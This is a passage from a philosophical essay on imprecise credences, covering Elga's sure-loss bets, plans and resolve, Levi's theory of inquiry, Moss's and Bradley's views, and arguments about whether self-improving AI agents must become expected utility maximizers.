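| Resolute | Accepts both, only A or only B, as planned | Accepts both |

Having a plan is not enough, because the agent may not follow it. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes a naive agent, which starts on the best available plan without considering whether it will follow through. Such an agent might plan to take only B, refuse A as the plan requires, and then refuse B because its rule permits that too.

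### Why foresight may not be enough

Backward induction works well for Γ-maximin, which determines what the agent will do about B. Gustafsson warns that the method often assumes an agent will still choose rationally after an irrational step. That assumption is harmless here because once the agent has refused A, its lowest expected value is at most 0 whatever it does about B.

The permissive rules don't settle the later choice, so an agent that follows one needs some other way to predict what it will choose. If it is sure it will refuse B, its first decision is between taking A alone and taking neither bet, and it may refuse A as well. Sud (2014) offers a forward-looking rule to prevent this. The agent must avoid a first step that could lead to a sequence no member of its credal set ranks highest, if another first step carries no such risk. Refusing A could lead to refusing both bets, which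 no member ranks highest, so the agent must accept A.

Accepting A rules out taking B alone, which is the best plan if the probability of rain is above 0.6. Vasco Grilo raised this point in an online exchange with Michael St Jules, who had argued that the agent should accept A to avoid ending up with neither bet. If the agent could choose among all four combinations at once, B alone would be permissible, so which plans are permissible depends on how the decisions are arranged. St Jules accepted this and replied that giving up one good plan is justified if it prevents a worse result.

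Sometimes looking ahead doesn't tell the agent which first step to avoid, because either one can lead to a course that no member of the set ranks highest. Bradley (2019), in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, notes that Sud's rule remains open to a problem of Hammond's with this structure. Elga's bets have the same structure if we change what follows A. Suppose that an agent that accepts A is not offered B but may cancel A for 1 dollar, while an agent that refuses A is offered B as before. Cancelling is better than keeping A when the probability of rain is above 0.64, so a permissive rule allows it. The agent could therefore accept A and then cancel it, losing a dollar for nothing, or it could refuse both bets, and no member of the set ranks either course highest.

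A resolute agent can plan to keep A, or to refuse A and take B, and then carry out the plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives a similar case from John Broome in which the uncertainty concerns values. Abraham must choose between obeying God and saving his son, and neither option is better, but they are not equally good either. He might reasonably set out for the mountain and then reasonably turn back, but this is worse than never having set out, because he has already damaged his son's trust. Precise probabilities would not help Abraham, so even an agent that has adopted a prior may need resolve if some of its values are incomparable.

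### Resolve and outside binding

Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The ropes took away that option, whereas an agent that relies on resolve can still depart from its plan.

Outside binding can also work by changing the payoffs. Suppose the agent plans to take only B. Before refusing A, it gives a friend a deposit that the friend keeps if the agent then refuses B. Accepting B is worth 25p − 10, which is −7.50 dollars at worst. With a deposit of more than 7.50 dollars, accepting B is better than refusing it under every member of the credal set, so even a myopic agent must accept. The agent then gets its deposit back without having changed its opinion about rain.

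*Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform* defends imprecise agents by appealing to this kind of binding. DiGiovanni explains that an agent that has bound itself and refused A has no decision left to make about B. The reply therefore avoids Elga's objection to plans, which was that they require different standards for the same choice. DiGiovanni concludes that Elga's argument gives the agent a reason to commit to avoiding sure losses, but no reason to hold precise credences.

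Grilo relayed a reply, written by the language model Claude, that a precise agent has no need to commit itself in advance, so an agent that does need to must have defective beliefs. St Jules answered that people who think their evidence supports no exact number would have to force themselves into a precise state. This seems a fair answer, and a commitment about B is also much narrower than a new prior. Grilo also pointed out that some agents can't commit themselves, or would dislike what a commitment involves. For them, adopting a prior may be the only way to get the gain.

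According to the same reply, commitment is either optional, in which case the agent may still refuse both bets, or required by something other than the agent's credences and rule. But the agent's own rule can require commitment. An agent that expects to toss a coin for each bet values its future choices at $2.50 and a commitment to accept both bets at $5, whatever the probability of rain. E-admissibility and maximality then require the commitment if the only other option is to leave the choices open. An agent with no definite forecast of how it will choose may be free not to commit.

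### Why should a past plan count?

Binding devices are not always available, and they can cost money. An agent that relies on resolve has to answer Elga's question about Sally. She has refused A, and B now has the same possible gains and losses as it would if A had never been offered. What reason does her earlier plan give her to accept B?

Gustafsson assumes Decision-Tree Separability, a general principle that underlies this question and resembles the condition in Hammond's theorem that the agent ignores its past. In *Time-slice rationality*, Hedden defends the related view that, for judging rationality, the relation between a person's present and future selves is not importantly different from that between two people. On such a view, an earlier self can influence a later one but has no special authority over it.

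DiGiovanni accepts this view and so rejects resolve as a requirement of rationality, despite defending commitments. In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni writes that forming an intention no more obliges a later self to act on it than declaring support for a social norm obliges other people to follow it. If the two selves together bring about a sure loss, the earlier self's inability to bind the later one may be at fault. Gustafsson answers a similar defence of cyclic preferences by saying that the preferences are why the agent cannot secure the better sequence. One could say the same of imprecise credences, but they are only part of the explanation, since an agent could have the same credences and still secure the better sequence by reliably finishing its plans.

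The post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* suggests treating something like cooperation with one's past self as a consideration in its own right, outside decision theory. This would give Sally a reason to accept B only if she cared about such cooperation, and Elga stipulates that she cares only about money.

A better reply is that an agent that follows E-admissibility needs very little resolve to carry out its plan. Suppose the plan is best under some member of the agent's credal set. At any point to which that member gives positive probability, the plan's next step is also best under that member conditioned on the evidence. E-admissibility therefore permits each of these steps. If Sally planned to take only B, carrying out her plan means accepting B, which E-admissibility already permits.

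Sticking to a plan requires more of a Γ-maximin agent. To buy the 40-cent ticket after seeing the first toss, as it planned, the agent has to override Γ-maximin, unless it uses an update rule that keeps the plan in force.

This gives Sally a way to avoid the loss, which is what matters when she decides whether to change herself, though it doesn't prove that she would be irrational to refuse B. If she can rely on herself to follow the plan, whether or not rationality requires it, a new prior would add nothing to her expected earnings from the two bets.

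### The comparison with Parfit's hitchhiker

In the forum discussion of Elga's paper, St Jules argued that precise agents need commitments too. His example was Parfit's hitchhiker, a traveller stranded in the desert whom a driver will rescue only if he expects to be paid in town. Once in town, the traveller gains nothing by paying. A traveller who cares only about his own future and decides afresh at each point will therefore not pay, and a driver who foresees this will leave him behind. St Jules argued that if a precise agent may commit itself to paying, an imprecise agent should be allowed to commit itself to accepting B.

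Grilo first denied there was a problem, arguing that the hitchhiker should commit as firmly as possible and that someone rescued by a perfectly accurate driver will pay. St Jules replied that this doesn't secure the rescue, because the driver makes the prediction before setting off. Grilo then accepted that a driver who demanded certainty would leave him in the desert, but called this a problem for him and not for the principle that only future consequences matter. That position is consistent, but it means that precise credences don't guarantee good results for an agent that cannot bind itself.

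The hitchhiker also needs a stronger commitment than Sally does. Whatever the probabilities, paying is worse than keeping the money, so the hitchhiker must do something that would not be permitted if the choice were made afresh. Sally only has to take one of two permitted options. But the hitchhiker benefits from being predictable, while nobody rewards Sally for her intentions, so her plan has value only if she carries it out.

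The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks why a hitchhiker who would willingly arrange for a bomb to punish non-payment shouldn't just pay without the bomb. DiGiovanni answers with the case of another traveller's mother, who values her child's survival as much as the child does. If she met the harmless driver in town after the rescue and he demanded that she burn 5 dollars, she would have no reason to do it. Unlike a mere intention, the bomb changes what happens if the hitchhiker doesn't pay.

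DiGiovanni allows that people usually carry out their intentions without difficulty when their relevant knowledge hasn't changed. Elga's bets meet this condition, since Sally's opinion about rain stays the same throughout. But that opinion leaves her free to accept or refuse B, so she also needs the habit of not reconsidering her plan.

### How a resolute agent differs from a precise one

If a resolute agent plans to take only B, an observer could explain its choices by a precise credence of 0.7. Four tests can show whether the agent otherwise differs from one that has that credence.

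One test is to add a small bonus to one of two options. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman called Kay cannot rank a six-day beach holiday against a painting course. Adding a seventh day at the beach doesn't settle the matter, so she isn't indifferent between them. If Bet A is offered on its own, an agent with a credence of 0.7 must accept it once the bookmaker adds more than 2.50 dollars to both outcomes. An imprecise agent that had resolved to refuse A, with no plan for bonuses, may go on refusing until the bonus exceeds 5 dollars. But if it had used a prior of 0.7 to plan for every bonus, it too would accept above 2.50 dollars, so the test reveals a difference in behaviour only for bonuses the plan doesn't cover.

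A problem the plan did not cover shows the same thing. Suppose the agent has resolved to accept both A and B, as an agent with a credence of 0.5 would. It is then unexpectedly offered insurance that costs 45 dollars and pays 100 if it rains. The precise agent buys the insurance, since it expects to gain 5 dollars. For the imprecise agent, the expected gain ranges from −35 to 35 dollars, so it may decline. If someone then offers it a bet that costs 45 dollars and pays 100 if it does not rain, it may decline that too and miss the certain 10-dollar profit from buying both.

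The agent could guard against this with a more general plan in which each choice limits the next. After declining the insurance, it would disregard every probability of rain above 0.45 when choosing. The second offer is then worth at least 10 dollars, and the agent must take it. This plan differs from Elga's narrowing proposal because the agent's opinion about the weather stays as wide as before. After many such choices, though, the agent may have only a narrow range of priors left to choose by, so protecting itself better against unforeseen hedges makes it behave more like a precise agent.

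In the third test, the agent becomes aware of a possibility it had not thought of. DiGiovanni calls this "awareness growth" and distinguishes it from changing one's credence in a familiar hypothesis by thinking harder. Suppose the agent has resolved to accept both bets, then realizes that the weather station might break down, in which case each bet loses 10 dollars. If a breakdown has probability s, accepting both bets no longer guarantees a gain, and its expected value is 5 − 25s dollars, which is positive only when s is below 0.2. If the agent's range for s runs from 0 to 0.3, refusing both bets is now best under some members of its credal set, such as one on which s is 0.3 and rain has probability 0.5 if the station works.

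A precise agent also has to think again, because its old probability function didn't cover a breakdown and so it can't find s by conditioning. It needs an exact value for s, whereas the imprecise agent can use a range. Here an agent does better to resolve to follow a plan than to bind itself to one, since an agent bound to accept both bets must do so even if it now expects to lose money. A sensible plan would let the agent reconsider when it conceives of a new possibility, but not whenever its thinking about rain shifts, since a plan reconsidered that often would hardly commit it to anything.

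The last test is how the agent chooses its plan. A precise agent with a credence of 0.7 ranks taking only B above accepting both bets. E-admissibility permits an imprecise agent to adopt either plan, or the plan of taking only A, and its credences don't narrow the choice further. Resolve can help the agent stick to a plan only after it has chosen one. An imprecise agent that wants to become precise is no better off, because it has to select a prior. If it instead keeps its credal set and commits only to a plan for the bets in front of it, it can postpone more of the selection, but it risks mishandling hedges that arrive later.

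### Ambiguity aversion spread over time

Bradley argues that rules which coordinate an agent's choices have their own drawback. He considers three that prevent it from refusing both of Elga's bets: Sud's, Sarah Moss's and Susanna Rinard's. On Moss's view, an agent identifies with one member of its credal set and seldom switches. Rinard's *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* treats a credal set as a case of vagueness, as does Roberts's *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence* (2013). On Rinard's view, if only some members permit an action, it is indeterminate whether the action is permissible. It is therefore indeterminate whether refusing each bet is permissible, but refusing both is determinately impermissible because no member permits it.

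Bradley's counterexample spreads Ellsberg's problem over two decisions. A third of the marbles are again red, and the rest are now blue or yellow. Someone will draw a marble, put it back and draw again. The agent first chooses whether to bet on red or blue for the first draw. Then, before seeing any marble, it chooses whether to bet on "not blue" or "not red" for the second. Each winning bet pays 1. The popular choices are again the bets with known chances, red and then "not red".

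As before, no member of the credal set supports both preferences. The probability of drawing blue ranges from 0 to 2/3 across the set, and the first preference requires it to be below 1/3 while the second requires it to be above 1/3. To have both preferences, an agent that followed Moss's account would have to switch members between the two choices every time, which the account rules out. Rinard's rule makes the pair determinately impermissible, and Sud's rule also excludes it.

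If b is exactly 1/3, the agent is indifferent in both decisions and might happen to make the popular choices. Bradley answers that real ambiguity aversion persists when the payoffs change slightly. If a later bet on blue paid slightly more than 1, many people would still prefer red, but an agent acting on a member with b at 1/3 would prefer blue.

The combined expected winnings show what is at stake:

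| First bet | Second bet | Expected winnings | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Not red | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red | Not blue | 4/3 − b | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| Blue | Not red | 2/3 + b | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| Blue | Not blue | 1 | 1 | 1 |

No other pair of choices is better than the popular pair under every member of the credal set. Being averse to ambiguity without paying a premium to avoid it is therefore much less costly than refusing both of Elga's bets. Maximality applied to whole plans would forbid refusing both bets but permit choosing red and then "not red".

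Bradley also holds that Γ-maximin makes the popular choices mandatory, whether or not the agent looks ahead. That is true if the agent considers each bet separately. But both draws come from the same urn, so a low chance of winning on blue means a high chance of winning on "not blue". An agent that adds up its winnings should be indifferent between that pair of bets and the popular pair.

A preference for the popular pair is harder to defend if it persists when blue and "not blue" each carry a small premium, like the extra pound in the earlier version of the urn. Even maximality would then forbid the pair, and a defender of coordination can reasonably say that an agent should not give up the premium. Bradley objects that people often cite Ellsberg's problem as a reason to allow imprecise credences, so anyone who dismisses ambiguity aversion weakens the case for them. The objection counts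 against defenders who rely on Ellsberg, but has less force against those who start from evidence too unspecific to support a number.

### Plans for an agent whose outlook will change

Elga's bets don't change the agent's opinions or preferences. An agent whose opinions or preferences will change needs to know which of its future selves to trust. In *Strategic Rationality*, Spohn argues that a strategy should specify what to do in each decision situation the agent might end up in, whereas ordinary strategies depend only on outside events. To form such a strategy, the agent must judge some possible future situations superior to others.

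Spohn (2025), in *Reflective choice*, turns this idea into a decision rule that covers changes of belief and of preference. He argues that neither choosing the best strategy by present standards nor sophisticated choice deals with such changes properly. A sophisticated chooser predicts what its later self will do, but that doesn't settle whether the later self will be wiser. Under reflective choice, the agent therefore makes a second-order assessment of how favourable each change would be. Ulysses can regard his state of mind near the Sirens as inferior and have himself tied up. An agent that expects a reliable weather forecast can regard its later opinion as superior and let that opinion guide it.

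An imprecise agent might reach a credence of 0.5 by learning from a forecast, or adopt it to earn 5 dollars. Either change would lead it to accept the two bets, but under Spohn's rule it could consistently regard the first as an improvement in its outlook and the second as a profitable distortion. It would then have a reason to prefer a plan to a new prior even if both earned the same. However, the rule takes as given which changes are favourable, so the agent still needs grounds for judging that a change of opinion without new evidence would be for the worse.

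## Levi on when an inquirer may change a credal state

Isaac Levi's theory of inquiry offers such grounds. According to the theory, an inquirer needs a reason to change its opinion, and the prospect of winning 5 dollars from a bookmaker is the wrong kind of reason. Levi developed the theory in *On indeterminate probabilities* (1974) and *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980) and refined it for decades.

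### What determines a credal state

An agent's full beliefs, in Levi's sense, are the propositions it takes for granted, so that it no longer counts their falsity as a serious possibility. Its credal state depends on both its full beliefs and its confirmational commitment. Levi (2007), in *Probability Logic and Logical Probability*, defines this commitment as a rule that assigns a credal state to each body of full belief the agent might come to have. If K is the agent's present body of full belief and C is its commitment, its credal state is C(K). The credal state can therefore change only if K or C changes.

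Levi also requires the commitment to be consistent across bodies of belief. The credal set for K together with new evidence E must result from conditioning every member of C(K) on E. An agent that learns E and keeps its commitment therefore updates prior by prior. Hanany and Klibanoff's update rule doesn't meet this requirement, because two agents with the same beliefs and the same original credal set can end up with different opinions if they had planned different bets.

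Levi keeps the requirement even when it makes an agent's opinions less definite. Suppose urn C contains 90 black balls and 10 white ones, and urn D contains 10 black and 90 white. Someone draws a ball, and the agent has no idea which urn it came from. The agent wins if the ball is black and from C, or white and from D, so its chance of winning is 0.9 whichever urn was used. If the agent learns that the ball is black, it wins only if the urn is C, and its probability of winning now ranges from 0 to 1. The philosopher Henry Kyburg would keep that probability at 0.9. In *Indeterminate Probability and Change of View*, Levi (2002) objects that Kyburg's approach derives a definite opinion about the urn from complete ignorance and one black ball.

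Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to base probability on logic, thought that an agent should never change its rule once it had adopted one. Levi thinks an agent may change its rule if it has a good reason, but needs no reason to keep it. An agent with a wide credal set therefore doesn't have to defend staying imprecise until it has reason to doubt its rule.

### Expansion, contraction and revision

Suppose the agent's probability of rain runs from 0.1 to 0.8, and it is certain that a forecaster predicts rain before 90% of wet days and 30% of dry ones. It reads the forecast, as it does every day, and comes to believe fully that the forecaster has predicted rain. Levi calls this routine expansion. The agent may decide to rely on a source, but it does not choose what the source will report. Under the agent's commitment, each probability p then becomes 3p/(1 + 2p), so its range becomes 0.25 to 0.92.

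Contraction reverses a step like this. If the agent finds reason to doubt that it read the forecast correctly, it may give up the belief that the forecaster predicted rain. If it has no other information about the forecast and keeps its commitment, its range goes back to 0.1 to 0.8. Levi judges a contraction by the value of the information it loses.

An agent can also expand by drawing a conclusion that its beliefs do not entail. Levi (2005), in *Degrees of Belief*, treats this as a decision with two aims, avoiding error and gaining valuable information. Each possible answer x to the agent's question has a probability Q(x) and a number M(x), which measures how much the agent would value the information it gains by ruling x out. The M-values add up to 1, but they are not degrees of belief. A conclusion that keeps some answers and rules out the rest is worth

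Q(answers kept) − q · M(answers kept),

where q is the agent's boldness, a number from 0 to 1. The agent does best to rule out x exactly when Q(x) < q · M(x).

For example, suppose the agent assigns probability 0.5 to dry weather tomorrow, 0.35 to light rain and 0.15 to heavy rain. It values information about each equally, so every M-value is 1/3, and its boldness is 0.6. It should then rule out any answer with a probability below 0.2, so it should rule out only heavy rain. Ruling out heavy rain is worth 0.45, compared with 0.40 for ruling out nothing and 0.30 for ruling out both kinds of rain. After this expansion, its probability of rain falls from 0.5 to 0.41.

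Practical interests can affect such a decision. Levi allows M to reflect simplicity, explanatory power or even a political agenda, so a gambler could give special weight to information about rain. An agent's interests can make it more willing to risk a mistake, but because q is at most 1, it never values a false conclusion above a true one.

An inquirer may have to widen a commitment before revising it. Suppose two inquirers share all their full beliefs, but one gives rain a probability range of 0.1 to 0.3 and the other 0.6 to 0.8. Neither can defend ruling out the other's range without begging the question. Both should therefore widen their range to 0.1 to 0.8, which leaves all the disputed probabilities open. Before running an experiment, they may want a narrower range that doesn't prejudge the result. Levi suggests keeping the priors that would not lead them to rule out any answer before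 they have the data. If M is 1/2 for rain and for no rain, and q is 0.6, these are the priors from 0.3 to 0.7.

If the inquirers are as bold as possible, with q equal to 1, the only prior left is 0.5. So Levi's theory can support a precise credence, and an agent that adopted it would accept both A and B. But the result depends on the question the inquirers ask. If they instead distinguished dry weather, light rain and heavy rain, and valued information about each equally, the same boldness would give rain a probability of 2/3, and only B would be worth taking. Levi accepts this dependence. He regards such a prior as a product of the inquirers' demands for information, which they can state and criticize.

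Levi also argues from the need to widen first that credal sets should be allowed at all. He considers an exact credence just as opinionated as a full belief. An agent with a credence of 0.2 that wants to consider 0.7 fairly must stop ruling it out, which it cannot do if it must always be precise. An agent that rewrites itself to hold one prior permanently therefore loses a way to discover that it chose badly.

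### Suspended judgment and unidentified judgment

In *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, Levi (1985) calls credences like those of the agent with the wide range "indeterminate", and reserves "imprecise" for an agent that is committed to one exact credence but can't identify it. The imprecise agent's set of probability functions is a list of hypotheses about its own opinion, only one of which is correct, whereas the indeterminate agent's set is its opinion. The indeterminate agent has suspended judgment among the functions in the set, perhaps from what Levi calls "a very clear and cool judgment" that the evidence supports no exact number.

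An agent that can't identify its credence needs clarification, while one that has suspended judgment needs inquiry, such as gathering evidence or examining its commitment. To clarify a credence, a statistician might ask the agent about a series of bets. A program that can inspect its own memory may be able to tell which remedy it needs. If it finds a single stored probability that it had failed to report, it can use that number without changing its mind. If it finds a set of probabilities, Levi would require a reason for settling on 0.5.

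### How to act while in suspense

According to Levi, having to act is not a reason to change a credal state, because an agent can choose without settling its opinion. It first rules out every option that isn't E-admissible. If several options remain, it may apply a second test, such as security, which favours the option with the highest minimum expected value. It doesn't have to use security, and may care about something else instead.

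When A or B is offered alone, accepting and refusing are both E-admissible. Refusing has the higher minimum, so the agent refuses each bet under the security test and still has no settled opinion about rain. Levi explains the popular choices in Ellsberg's problem similarly. The agent chooses the bets with known chances because they are more secure, although it doesn't prefer them overall.

This procedure agrees with Γ-maximin for a single bet but can differ from it when there are more options. Suppose the agent may take A, take B or take neither, and can't take both or toss a coin. At every probability of rain, one of the bets is worth at least 2.5 dollars, so taking neither is not E-admissible. A has a higher minimum than B, −5 dollars against −7.5, so Levi's agent takes A. A Γ-maximin agent takes neither. Levi's agent will therefore refuse A when A is the only bet, but take it when B is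 also available, even though it doesn't want B. Levi accepts such reversals. An agent that has suspended judgment has no complete ranking of its options, so its choices need not fit one.

### A tax is not a proof of irrationality

Refusing both bets gives up 5 dollars. In *Money Pumps and Diachronic Books* (2002), Levi answers arguments that appeal to such losses, although he discusses cyclical preferences and failures to update by conditioning, not Elga's bets. Rabinowicz explains the dispute in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch Books*. An agent with cyclical preferences might prefer y to x, z to y and x to z, and be willing to pay a small fee for each exchange. If a trader makes three offers and repeats any that the agent refuses, the agent will make all three exchanges, even if it knows the trader will do this and reasons backwards from the last offer. It ends up with x, which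 it had at the start, and has paid three fees.

Levi replies that the agent never chooses an option that is worse in every state than another option it has at the time. Refusing all three exchanges would be better, but at the first offer the agent can only accept or refuse that offer and predict what it will do later. Its preferences cost it money, as a tax would, and paying a tax isn't irrational. The same reply applies to Elga's case. As Chandler pointed out, the agent in that case never chooses between taking both bets and taking neither. Levi's advice to consider the two bets together is only for an agent that can settle both decisions at once.

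Rabinowicz answers that we can suppose the agent could have decided on the whole series but dealt with each offer separately. The better option was then available, but the agent didn't consider it. Arguments about simultaneous bets have this structure too, so Levi can't accept them and reject arguments about bets spread over time. Rabinowicz concludes that both kinds of argument show only what an agent needs if it wants to make decisions one by one. This seems the right way to read Elga's case too. Precise credences let an agent deal with each bet as it arrives. That is convenient and can be worth giving something up for, but it doesn't make precise credences the right response to the evidence.

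### Identifying with one member of the set

Sarah Moss's "Credal Dilemmas" (2015) gives precise numbers a larger role in action. On this view, as Lennertz describes it in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* (2022), an agent with a credal set has to identify with one of its members to act, and may do what that member recommends. The agent may later identify with a different member even if it has learned nothing new.

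In Moss's example, your mother must move in with you or with your sister in a distant city, and you can't tell where she would be happier. You conclude that she will probably move in with you, so you refuse to trade five local bus tickets, which she could use, for 5,000 air miles. The next morning you have second thoughts. You now expect to visit your sister's city often, so you refuse to trade 5,000 miles for six bus tickets. Making both trades would have gained you a bus ticket. Moss thinks both refusals can be rational, even if you knew that both offers were coming, because people can reasonably change their minds in this way.

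To refuse both A and B, an agent would have to identify first with a probability of at least 0.6 and then with one of at most 0.4. Moss thinks people usually can't switch so quickly or so easily, and that refusing both would therefore usually be irrational. This protection depends on human psychology, however. A program that can identify with a new member without effort could switch between the two offers, and Moss's view would then permit the loss unless some further rule prevented the switch.

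Lennertz argues that identifying with a credence of 0.5 in rain means accepting that the probability of rain is 0.5. Acceptance, which Lennertz takes from the philosophers Michael Bratman and L. Jonathan Cohen, means treating a proposition as a premise in deciding what to do. An agent can do this for practical reasons and without believing the proposition. So it could accept 0.5 while it deals with the bookmaker, take both bets, and still report a range of 0.1 to 0.8 when asked about the weather. Levi's agent doesn't need such a premise, since it can compare minimum values directly. But acceptance explains how wanting 5 dollars could be a good reason to use a number without being a reason to believe it.

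### When an agent can rewrite its opinions at will

People usually can't form a belief just because someone offers to pay them, which makes it easy to dismiss payment as a reason for belief. A program that can edit its own credal set can do this, so the case for Levi's premise has to rest on what the payment is evidence for, and the 5 dollars are not evidence about the weather. If the bookmaker changed the stakes so that A broke even at a probability of 0.75 and B at 0.65, an agent that wanted to take both bets would need a credence of about 0.7 instead of 0.5, and its opinion about rain would then depend on the bookmaker's stakes.

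The rewrite would therefore not be a justified change of opinion, but the agent may still have good reason to carry it out. If it is sure to refuse both bets otherwise and has no cheaper way to get the money, E-admissibility requires it to adopt a credence of 0.5 if doing so costs less than 5 dollars. Levi's point about taxes no longer supports staying the same, because doing so is worse in every state than another option the agent has at the time.

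Levi could accept this and still deny that the agent has a reason to believe that the probability of rain is 0.5. He grants that an agent may move from one coherent credal state to another without being able to justify the change. Similarly, an agent may have an excellent reason to take a pill that causes a belief but no evidence for the belief itself.

The distinction also affects whether the new credence would last. After the rewrite, the agent needs no reason to keep its new commitment unless something calls it into doubt. But if it remembers that it adopted 0.5 only to win 5 dollars, and it cares whether its opinions are justified, that memory is a good reason to suspend judgment again. To keep the new credence, the agent would also have to forget why it adopted 0.5, stop caring about justification or lose the ability to revise its commitment. Each of these changes is more drastic than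 taking two bets requires, since the agent could earn the same 5 dollars by resolving to take both bets or by accepting 0.5 as a premise for that purpose.

Levi's premise gives an agent that cares only about money no reason to refuse the rewrite. Such an agent would decide based on how the new credence would affect its other decisions.

### Whether any precise credence would be arbitrary

Anthony DiGiovanni also denies that rules for forming beliefs should be based on how well they perform. DiGiovanni thinks an agent should have imprecise credences when its information is so ambiguous that any exact number would be arbitrary. How imprecise they should be depends on the evidence, so the imprecision can be slight for everyday matters and severe for the distant future. DiGiovanni doubts that unlimited computing power would always justify an exact number.

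If the evidence always fixed a unique credence, as Vasco Grilo maintained in the 2026 forum debate, choosing that credence would not be arbitrary. But it is hard to see what credence the evidence would fix in Elga's example of the stranger with the toothpaste and the jellyfish.

A more modest reply is that people can have good reasons they can't state. Mathematicians often judge correctly that a conjecture is true long before anyone can prove it, and nobody calls those judgments arbitrary. In Levi's terms, a person who seems to have suspended judgment may have a definite opinion that needs clarifying. That will sometimes be true, and a record of successful guesses would be good evidence for it. But this reply doesn't help an agent that has examined its own state and found only a set of credence functions.

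The charge of arbitrariness also applies to credal sets, since nothing in the evidence about rain seems to favour a range of 0.1 to 0.8 over one of 0.12 to 0.77. But E-admissibility leaves each of the two bets optional on either range, whereas the choice between precise credences of 0.5 and 0.7 determines whether the agent takes A. A credal set therefore makes the agent's decisions depend less on arbitrary numbers in this case, although a small change in an endpoint would matter if that endpoint were close to 0.4 or 0.6.

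## Whether self-improving AI agents converge on precise expected utility

Some AI theorists have argued that a capable agent could not afford to stay imprecise, whatever its evidence supports. Their argument concerns only what an agent loses by not maximizing expected utility:

1. An agent that does not maximize expected utility can end up with less than it could have had for certain.
2. A capable agent will notice this.
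3. If it can rewrite itself, it can prevent such losses by becoming an expected utility maximizer.
4. So capable agents that can rewrite themselves will become expected utility maximizers.

*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley 2023) traces the argument to a 2007 paper in which the AI researcher Steve Omohundro tried to derive expected utility theory from the avoidance of "vulnerabilities". Omohundro repeated the idea in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), where a vulnerability is anything that makes a system lose resources without benefit. Yudkowsky later argued that many theorems from different starting points lead to expected utility, so an agent that never defeats its own purposes must look like an expected utility maximizer. If this argument is right, it should apply to an agent with a credal set.

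### What the theorems assume

Thornley denies that any theorem establishes the first premise. The usual candidate is the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, on which an agent's preferences fit expected utility maximization if and only if they satisfy the axioms of completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Completeness requires the agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. None of these axioms mentions losses. Dutch book arguments do concern sure losses, but they constrain only credences. The complete class theorem concerns policies that are worse than some alternative, but it assumes that the agent already has complete preferences in any given circumstances.

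Money-pump arguments are meant to show that violating the axioms exposes an agent to losses. Suppose an agent has an imprecise credence in rain of 0.1 to 0.8 and holds a ticket that pays 10 dollars if it rains. Someone offers to buy the ticket for 4 dollars and then to sell it back for 5. Selling is favourable if the probability of rain is below 0.4, and buying back is favourable if it is above 0.5, so E-admissibility and maximality permit each trade considered on its own. An agent that makes both trades ends up with the same ticket and one dollar less.

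However, neither rule forces the agent to make both exchanges. Thornley proposes that in such cases an agent should never choose an option if it earlier turned down one it prefers. Under this policy, the agent can give up the ticket for 4 dollars, but it won't take back a ticket that costs it a dollar.

The policy never makes an agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive and it foresees the offers and its own later choices. Suppose the agent turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The policy could make it act against a preference only if Y were worse than X and Z were worse than Y. But then Z would also be worse than X, and an agent that looked ahead would have taken X.

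The policy also prevents the loss in Elga's case if it is applied to whole sequences of choices. Once the agent has refused Bet A, it can no longer get the certain 5 dollars from accepting both bets. Refusing Bet B too would leave it with nothing, which is worse than that 5 dollars, so the policy requires it to accept B. Its present choice then depends on a past refusal, so anyone who accepts Elga's argument about Sally will deny that rationality requires the policy. But the convergence argument concerns what capable agents will do, and an agent could follow the policy even if rationality doesn't require it.

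The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that theorems always have assumptions. He proved a small theorem about agents that put a price on every exchange, but noted that such prices already assume completeness. Thornley replied that this theorem shows only that agents with cyclic preferences are liable to lose out, not that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid losses. Shah granted that no theorem derives expected utility from avoiding losses alone, but he thought this was an odd standard and said that people had already noticed the gap. They still disagreed mostly about whether earlier writers had made a mistake.

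### Would a capable agent remove every weakness?

Bales (2025), in *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, also questions the first premise, because no money pump supports the continuity axiom. An agent that would pay a penny to avoid any chance of a disaster, however small, violates the axiom without suffering a sure loss.

Bales is more concerned with whether capable AI systems would remove every weakness that a money pump could exploit. Developers and competition will push AI systems to become more competent, but companies also face competition, and many company boards still decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. Such a weakness does harm only if someone is able and willing to exploit it. Removing it does not protect an agent from people who lie to it, threaten it or know more than it does. The effort might do more good elsewhere, and choosing consistently across all possible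 situations may require more computation than any agent can perform.

An agent can also judge a rewrite to be bad by its present preferences. Suppose it prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. A successor with transitive preferences must drop at least one of these, and if it comes to prefer X to Z, it may pay to swap Z for X, which its predecessor thinks harmful. An agent with a credal set has less reason to reject a rewrite, because E-admissibility permits a successor that adopts any member of the set as its prior.

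Bales also points out that any behaviour maximizes some utility function if we can choose the function freely. Someone who pays a penny each time to exchange an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple may value different foods at different times. The conclusion of the convergence argument therefore rules out no behaviour unless we specify what the agent values. Elga's example meets this condition because the agent cares only about money, and given that, no probability of rain makes refusing both bets the best plan.

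Bales concludes that AI systems are under pressure at most to approximate expected utility maximization, especially in the situations they are likely to meet. For an imprecise agent, these would be situations in which it is often offered both halves of a hedge.

### Two people and a pizza

The best reply to Thornley is *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell 2023), which argues that agents with incomplete preferences can often gain by completing them. It treats such an agent as a group whose members can each veto a trade. In its example, John and David share a pizza. David gives mushroom a utility of 1, pepperoni 2 and anchovy 3, while John gives mushroom 2, pepperoni 3 and anchovy 1. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either.

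A simplified version shows how they can gain. Suppose John and David will receive a mushroom pizza with a probability of 20% and an anchovy pizza with a probability of 80%. If they get mushroom, someone will offer to exchange it for anchovy, and John will veto the exchange. If they get anchovy, someone will offer pepperoni, and David will veto that. Before they know which pizza they will get, they can sign a contract that limits their vetoes:

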